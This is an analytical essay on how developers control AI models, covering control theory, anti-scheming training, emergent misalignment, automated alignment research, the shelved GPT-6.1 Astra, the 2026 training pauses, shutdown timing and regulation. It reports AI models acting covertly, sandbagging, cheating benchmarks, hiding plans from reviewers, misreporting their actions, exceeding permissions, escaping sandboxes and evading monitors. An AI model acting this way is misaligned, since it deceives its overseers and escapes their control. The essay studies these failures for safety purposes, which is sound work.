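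Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, separate three things that people tend to assume when they try to control a model:

- Reachability: from a given starting text, some input produces the desired output.
- Controllability: this is possible from every starting text, or in practice from a large share of them.
- Calibration: the output matches what the user asked for.

They estimate reachability by sampling, without needing to know the model's internals. Suppose the outputs fall into N groups, and we want to find every group that appears with probability at least p. The chance of missing a particular one of these groups in m samples is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. With ten groups and p = 0.05, 104 samples bring this below 5 per cent.

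In one experiment, three small models had to write stories with a given level of formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, the user's message gave the requested score, the story's score, and whether the story was too formal or too informal. None of the models could reach the whole range within five turns without examples, and only two could when given five examples. Even with the feedback after each attempt, the models often overshot the target.

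Larger models did better, but even the largest, with 14 billion weights, missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average when it had no examples. Choosing at random would miss by about 0.33. Image generators had similar trouble. When asked for between 0 and 20 objects, the best one was typically off by 3.5.

These models are far smaller than frontier models, and Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees don't carry over to a different task or set of inputs. The method also ignores outputs rarer than p, which limits its use for safety work. They suggest sorting outputs into two groups, safe and unsafe. Finding an unsafe output that appears once in a million samples, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 3.7 million samples for each starting text. Even that assumes the inputs come from a fixed distribution, whereas an attacker looks for the worst input.

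### Perrier's case for control theory

Perrier thinks alignment researchers should use this kind of mathematics much more. He argues that many of their results are observations about particular models, so their methods are hard to compare and come with no guarantee beyond the conditions tested. He also sees a coordination problem, since one team may change the training data while another adds a filter, without a shared account of how the changes interact. His proposed "Alignment Control Stack" has ten layers, from the physical hardware up to society, and for each layer he asks what one can measure and change. A fault in the training data at one layer could undermine a good filter at the next.

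To show how the layers connect, he adds an action to the simple model of toxicity described earlier. The developer subtracts an update u from the weights w, with some random noise, and the toxicity y is again c·w plus noise. With the same numbers as before, w = (2, −1, 3) and c = (1, 0, 2), and no noise, toxicity is 8. If the developer wants to lower it to 3, the smallest update that does so is (1, 0, 2), which leaves the weights at (1, −1, 1).

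Suppose the same weights also determine how honest the model is, through a second list d = (0, 1, 1). The update lowers honesty from 2 to 0. A different update, (5, 0, 0), also lowers toxicity to 3 but leaves honesty at 2. A developer that measures only toxicity sees the same result from both updates, and has some reason to prefer the first because it changes the weights less.

With both lists, the developer could easily choose the harmless update. The mathematics helps by making clear that a precise intervention requires knowing how the weights affect every behaviour that matters. Perrier doesn't show how to obtain this knowledge for a real model. In response to the objection that such methods are infeasible, he points to stochastic control, which works with probabilities and can estimate how uncertain a controller's influence is. An honest estimate would be useful to a regulator, but someone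 still has to run experiments to get the probabilities.

### Training against covert actions

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported trying to train two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They taught the models a short set of principles against deception and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. In tests that differed from the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent, and o4-mini's fell from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent.

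A thirtyfold drop shows that training is a strong actuator. It is less clear what the training changed, because the trained models also wrote more often that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, and that the models acted covertly more often when they were less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore come from evaluation awareness and might not appear in real use. In terms of the toy example, the training changed at least two quantities, and the main score measured only one.

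### Emergent misalignment

Training can also have large effects that nobody intended. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known case, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. The model then produced harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including instructions for users to electrocute themselves, suggestions of violence as a way to make quick cash, and arguments for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

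Narrow training doesn't seem to damage a model's good behaviour in every case. In the controls reported in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented insecure code as educational. The apparent purpose of the code seems to matter as well as its content. A developer that checked the code only for flaws would have missed the difference between a harmless dataset and a harmful one.

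Other researchers have since produced the effect by training models on bad advice in many fields, and by reinforcement learning in which models learned to exploit flaws in their tasks. Reinforcement learning is a more practical concern for developers, since they use it all the time and their tasks do have flaws. Even training on data in which no single example is harmful has caused the effect. Training a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, has been enough. For the block of 16 million weights above, such an adapter has 8,000 numbers.

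The three main explanations are that training strengthens a "misaligned persona" already present in the model, that the model infers an intention from the data, and that the training process itself is the cause. Domingues and colleagues point out that these explanations make competing predictions, but each is based on different models and data, so nobody can yet say which is right.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Many studies use fewer than 50 questions, sometimes fewer than ten, and rely on another model to judge the answers. Changing the judge or the pass mark can shift the result considerably, and a model that has only become less capable can look misaligned. To get better measurements, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, from deception to advice on dangerous weapons. They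 left out test items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same questions with good answers, and these models hardly became more misaligned. This is good evidence that the bad answers caused the change, although the researchers trained each model only once on each dataset.

Researchers found that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. A developer that lowers the overall rate may therefore reduce one kind of misbehaviour and leave another. Existing remedies reduce emergent misalignment but do not eliminate it. Some only hide it, so the model passes standard tests but still misbehaves when a particular context triggers it.

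Broad effects can be useful too. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted, and it also behaved better when nobody interrupted it. Steering models would be much harder if developers had to train them for every situation separately. However, developers can't predict how far the effects of particular training will spread, or in which direction.

### Automated researchers and ten measured failures

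The best evidence that developers can steer without such predictions comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents worked on small open models, mostly one failure at a time.

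Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received its scores and tried again, with access to the others' results. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that the method had closed:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to close the gap between a model's score and a perfect score on three to five benchmarks. A model that rises from 60 to 80 out of 100, for example, has closed half the gap. The agents' result was the geometric mean of the fractions closed, which is 0 if a method closes the whole gap on one benchmark and none of it on another, so a method had to improve every benchmark. The evaluators rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

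The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. The leading method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further tests worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In audits, where another model held longer conversations to provoke misconduct, the trained models did better in almost every case. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. Using several independent measures therefore seems to reduce the risk that training raises the score without changing the behaviour.

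The failures became less common but didn't disappear, so "mitigate" in the title is accurate. In comparison runs on sycophancy, for instance, the complete system closed 23 to 29 per cent of the gap. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would go through.

Repairing one failure can worsen another, so the researchers ran a more realistic trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. They rejected any method that made one of the ten significantly worse, made the model more aware of tests, or made it refuse more harmless requests. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best method reached an alignment score of 65 per cent, using about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training,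 scored 72 per cent. A score of 65 per cent is impressive for so little data, but it covers only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was working on, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated to raise their scores in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied the format of a benchmark into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents made little effort to avoid detection.

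This is feedback control in Ashby's sense. The agents needed no theory of how a network produces sycophancy, because they could measure it, change something and measure again, hundreds of times. The approach depends on good measurements and a fast loop that takes little compute. Chen and colleagues say it has nothing to optimise when a failure is unknown or has no benchmark, and that it will be slow for failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days. So a developer's control over a behaviour is limited by how well it can measure that behaviour.

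### GPT-6.1 Astra

A large company with a good benchmark can still have trouble when it wants two behaviours that conflict. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the new model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests, and in some of them gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to exceed its permissions without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

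Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

A hypothetical agent meets 100 obstacles, of which 80 are ordinary problems, such as a missing file, and 20 are real limits, such as a server it has no permission to use. If it always pushes on, it solves the 80 problems but breaks the 20 limits, and if it always stops, it breaks no limits but leaves the 80 problems unsolved. Training that only makes the agent more or less persistent in general can't improve one of these results without making the other worse. As in Ashby's table, a regulator that responds to different disturbances in the same way gets different outcomes. The agent has to learn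 to tell the two kinds of obstacle apart, which is harder than learning to be more or less persistent.

OpenAI doesn't yet know what caused the decline. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will look for the cause, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. For this to work, the graders must recognise when an agent has gone around a real limit, even if the agent doesn't report it. The agent must then respect such limits when it works with servers, files and permissions that were not in its training, and OpenAI can find out whether it does only by testing the trained model.

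## The action condition and stopping, restricting or recalling a model

OpenAI could not get GPT-6.1 Astra to stay reliably within its permissions, but it could decide not to release the model. Blunt actions like this take much less understanding than retraining does. A developer can also halt a training run, cut an agent off from the network, reserve a feature for a few customers or withdraw a product without knowing what went wrong inside the model.

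A developer needs the technical ability to stop a model, somebody with the authority to do it, and the willingness to accept the losses from stopping it. Suppose an engineer notices at night that an agent is copying customer records. If the engineer can't reach the server the agent runs on, the developer lacks the ability. If the engineer can reach it but needs approval from a director who is asleep, nobody available has the authority. If the director wakes up and decides not to interrupt a run that has already cost $2 million, the developer has both but lacks the willingness.

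Leveson's action condition clearly covers the ability to act, but whether it also covers authority depends on who the controller is. A company can give itself permission to turn off its own computers. For an engineer, though, a shutdown system that rejects the command for lack of permission is as useless as one with a broken switch. Carlucci and colleagues' composite company had a gap of this kind, because its documents did not name anyone who could pause a model already in use.

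The goal and the rule for choosing commands, which are other parts of the control loop, cover willingness to act. Barrett and colleagues classify an operator's refusal to take a profitable system offline under the control algorithm. A company therefore meets the action condition if it can stop a dangerous model, even if it chooses not to, but it may still lose control. A developer can always turn off its computers, but that ability doesn't show that it meets the other conditions.

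### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their own work in the summer and autumn of 2026:

| Company and period | What it stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack | Frontier models in research clusters, if they could run code or use tools with internet access | Work that OpenAI had moved to more secure systems |
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller-scale training, other research, customer products |
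| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs to test the safeguards |
| OpenAI, September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Apparently, customers' use of released models |
| Anthropic, from 23 July | Outside firms' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | In-house tests, after a brief pause |
| Anthropic, several weeks in summer | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Other reinforcement learning |

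Soon after the attack, OpenAI restored a restricted way for models to run code, then reviewed workloads one by one to decide which could resume. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer-facing products continued during the two-week pause. OpenAI paused training for future versions of Astra the longest. It restarted the largest of these runs on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

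The September pause, which followed an agent's escape through a gap in a network filter, was broader. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI had to run further simulated attacks on its own defences and confirm that it had closed the gap before ending the pause. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as counting 11 days, starting from the incident on 20 September. OpenAI stopped only the affected run that day and decided on the wider pause afterwards.

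Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes Anthropic's pauses, which covered less. By 31 August, the company had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, but it kept some high-risk environments closed until a person could review them, and others until it had a better classifier. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* notes that the company gave no date for resuming the outside tests.

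Both companies stopped large computing jobs, kept them stopped for days or weeks, and restarted them selectively, which is good evidence that they are able to do so. But OpenAI already had this ability on 27 June, when its on-call staff advised against stopping the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. By late July it knew what the agents had done and had become more willing to stop jobs.

The pauses are weaker evidence that a developer would stop before anything goes wrong. Almost all of them followed an incident, when a pause is easiest to justify to staff and investors. OpenAI's decision on 7 August to slow down work on Astra is a partial exception, because it was based on test results. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company's own framework required this. But OpenAI was still dealing with the consequences of the attack at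 the time. GPT-6.1 Astra is probably a better example of willingness to stop, since OpenAI gave up a planned product because of internal tests.

The cost of the pauses is hard to estimate. OpenAI says only that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing for its investigation of the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which doesn't include the cost of the idle training runs. Some costs continue after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had moved many employees, including around 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy work since early April.

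The two companies also disagreed about whether a pause was necessary. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in mid-August that developers who followed the safeguards in its 186-page report would not have to pause work on its most capable models. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed narrower pauses of its own. Both companies were preparing to go public, and a long pause could delay the products investors were paying for. None of the 2026 pauses lasted long enough to show what either company would do if stopping meant missing a generation of models.

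Outsiders also had to rely on the companies' statements to know when work stopped and started. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October.

### Restricting and withdrawing a product

A developer can limit a released model by controlling who may use it and for what. After giving a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions, OpenAI planned to extend access to more people doing defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, the limit depends partly on the model refusing requests. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses classifiers as a second barrier and applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky.

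OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, describes a monitoring system that can stop a customer's agent partway through a task, but only under certain conditions. On the Responses programming interface, OpenAI can automatically stop a flagged task if the customer's software uses features that let OpenAI recognise the next request as part of the same conversation. Without those features, OpenAI still monitors the requests and can alert the customer, but it doesn't stop the conversation. The system doesn't operate on the Chat Completions interface, although other safety checks do.

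The difference arises because an agent's work consists of many separate requests. If OpenAI blocks one but can't tell which later requests come from the same agent, the customer's software can resend the whole history and continue. OpenAI has to follow an agent to stop it, so in this case the ability to act depends on the ability to observe.

Withdrawing a model is easiest when nobody outside the company uses it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) deactivated the internal research model involved, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. The company held every copy of the model and had no customers to compensate.

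In June 2026, Anthropic suspended its latest models, including Claude Fable 5. It had opened another model, Mythos, to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. The suspension annoyed customers, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security company, said that access to Mythos didn't necessarily need restricting yet, because finding a weakness is a long way from carrying out an attack with it. The suspension confirms that a developer can withdraw a model that runs on computers under its control. It also shows that customers, some of whom use these models to defend themselves, bear part of the burden. The more businesses depend on a model, the more disruptive it will be to withdraw it, even though the technical step stays the same.

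### When a working stop button is too late

Suppose an agent takes one action every ten seconds, and the monitoring system alerts somebody 30 minutes after the first harmful action. By then, the agent has taken 180 actions. If 1,200 agents behave the same way, about as many as METR (2026) counted on the message board in July, they have taken 216,000. Suppose also that staff need another 30 minutes to decide, which is the time OpenAI allows them to rule out a false alarm, and that shutting everything down takes five minutes:

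| Stage | Minutes since the first harmful action | Actions by one agent | Actions by 1,200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff receive the alert | 30 | 180 | 216,000 |
| Staff decide to stop | 60 | 360 | 432,000 |
| The agents stop | 65 | 390 | 468,000 |

Whether 65 minutes is too long depends on how soon the harm becomes irreversible. An agent that needs 20 actions to find a secret password and publish it will finish in 200 seconds, so the stop comes more than an hour too late. An agent stealing a large model's weights would need longer, about five and a half hours to copy 2 terabytes at 100 megabytes a second. After 65 minutes it would have less than a fifth of the weights, so the stop would still prevent the theft.

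The delay matters more if a large fleet of agents can divide a task among themselves. At this speed, one agent would need almost 28 hours to try 10,000 possible passwords, which leaves plenty of time to intervene, but 1,200 agents working together would need only about a minute and a half.

Any procedure that waits for a person to decide will probably take at least 200 seconds. For fast harms, the developer has to block the action before it happens, as Anthropic's new classifier is supposed to do, or hold certain actions until somebody approves them. It can also slow the agent down. At one action every five minutes, publishing the password would take 100 minutes, and the 65-minute loop would be fast enough. But a customer who pays for speed may not want an agent that slow.

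The incident of 20 September provides timings for a real loop of this kind. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. Business Standard adds that the failure caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped.

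That comes to about 168 minutes, nearly nine-tenths of it after a person had acknowledged the alert. At one action every ten seconds, an agent could have taken about 1,000 actions in that time. The problems were a faulty actuator and an unclear rule about who should do what when it failed, so better detection would hardly have helped. A drill would probably have exposed both problems. The agent was only sending questions to a chatbot, and OpenAI considered the incident much less severe than some earlier ones.

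An automatic stop also won't work if the monitor misses the actions that should trigger it. The Straits Times reports that, in a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

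During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environment. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate despite their isolation. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed training. It also reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is reassuring about easy escapes but doesn't rule out difficult ones, which later models will be better at.

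### Published weights

These actions all require the model to run on computers controlled by the developer or by a partner it can instruct. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anybody can download them and run the model independently. The developer can remove the file from its site, but it can't delete the downloaded copies, see what people do with them, or make anybody install a fix. Users can also undo some of the safety training. If somebody steals a closed model's weights, the developer loses control of that copy in the same way.

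When OpenAI delayed its own open model in July 2025, Sam Altman said that weights can't be recalled once they are out and that OpenAI wanted to get the release right, according to Liberal.gr, a Greek news site relaying TechCrunch's report. The decision to publish an open model is therefore the developer's last chance to act. Unlike a fault in Astra, a fault that the developer discovers a week later is permanent.

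Open models also limit what a developer achieves by restricting a closed one. OpenAI expects that open models will soon have capabilities comparable to those of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack. If an open model matches a restricted function after eight months, the restriction has gained at most eight months. That time can be valuable if companies use it to repair their software.

How long this period lasts depends on the task, since an open model can catch up in one skill while still behind in others. In an early example reported by Liberal.gr, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K2 in the week of OpenAI's delay, and it beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several tests of coding by agents. GPT-4.1 was only about three months old, although it wasn't OpenAI's strongest model. A developer that wants to know how much time a restriction will gain has to compare open and closed models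 on the ability it is restricting, because a general ranking could be badly misleading.

### Rivals and coordinated pacing

A pause may also achieve little if rivals continue. Suppose one developer would finish a dangerous model in 10 months and its closest rival in 11. If the leader pauses for three months, the rival builds the first such model, only one month later than the leader would have. If the rival is six months behind, the same pause delays the first model by the full three months. A pause by the leader alone therefore delays the first dangerous model by the length of the pause or the length of its lead, whichever is shorter.

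Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 relies on this argument and no longer commits the company to pausing alone when competitors are close behind. The argument is sound about when the first dangerous model would arrive, but that is all it considers. A pause can also make the leader's model safer, which matters if the leader has millions of customers or if its agents have just broken into another company's systems. It may also influence rivals. And each developer can use the argument to justify continuing because the others do, even if all of them would prefer to stop.

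If both developers in the example pause for three months, the first dangerous model arrives three months later and neither falls behind the other. Anthropic supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out three steps in a September 2026 essay: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination within the industry, and international cooperation. Altman backed the call, and the shared limits he and Greg Brockman later proposed would also need several companies to act together.

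Verifying a pause is essential because each company would gain by secretly continuing while its rivals paused. Public announcements are not enough, since a competitor that had stopped work in September and waited for OpenAI to announce its restart would have lost three weeks. Embedded evaluators with access to the company's computing records could check whether a large training run was active.

The companies may also lack the authority to coordinate a pause. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and a joint pause can look like such an agreement even when its purpose is safety. TechSpot reports that the call to slow down has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. The developers are able to pause, and their leaders say they are willing, but they may need a government's permission.

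### The powers of governments

The US government had little formal part in the decisions of 2026. When OpenAI slowed Astra in August, a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans. Rep. Ted Lieu's website describes a proposed AI Kill Switch Act, one of several responses by lawmakers to the recent security incidents.

The European Commission has stronger powers on paper. Under the European Union's AI Act, it can demand that the provider of a general-purpose model reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce these demands with fines of up to 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI and Anthropic attributed their training pauses to incidents and their own tests,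 not to a demand from the Commission, so the pauses don't show how these powers would work in practice.

The Commission's power is also limited to the European market, so it may not reach a model that a company in California uses only internally, as OpenAI did with the model behind the Hugging Face attack. A recall can end the sale of a hosted model within hours, but it can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. The Commission also has to learn about the danger before it can act, usually from the developer.

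A power to halt all AI development would avoid some of these limits, but EleutherAI, a research group known for its open language models, points out that it would also concentrate a huge amount of control in the hands of a regulator. The group suggests that a reliable early warning system could partly replace central control, because people in many places could respond to the same information.

EleutherAI built a mathematical model to explore how much warning there might be. It divides the AI labour used to build new AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Uncooperative work makes later systems harder to oversee and correct. Some cooperative work produces uncooperative systems by accident, while monitoring and repair reduce their number. Under EleutherAI's central estimates, about 25 per cent of the labour ends up uncooperative. Making detection and repair three to six times more effective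 would keep the share just under 10 per cent, EleutherAI's somewhat arbitrary threshold for high risk.

In the runs that go badly, the uncooperative share typically passes 20 per cent about 1.4 years after AI labour starts contributing as much as human labour. In the fastest runs, this takes about five months. These figures are rough, because EleutherAI assumes that all misbehaviour tends to reproduce itself in later systems, which it says is not true today, and many of the other inputs are informed guesses. The comparison with lawmaking is still worrying, because the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and its power to enforce a recall began more than five years later. A government that waits for a clear warning before starting to write such a law would probably be too late in most of the bad runs.
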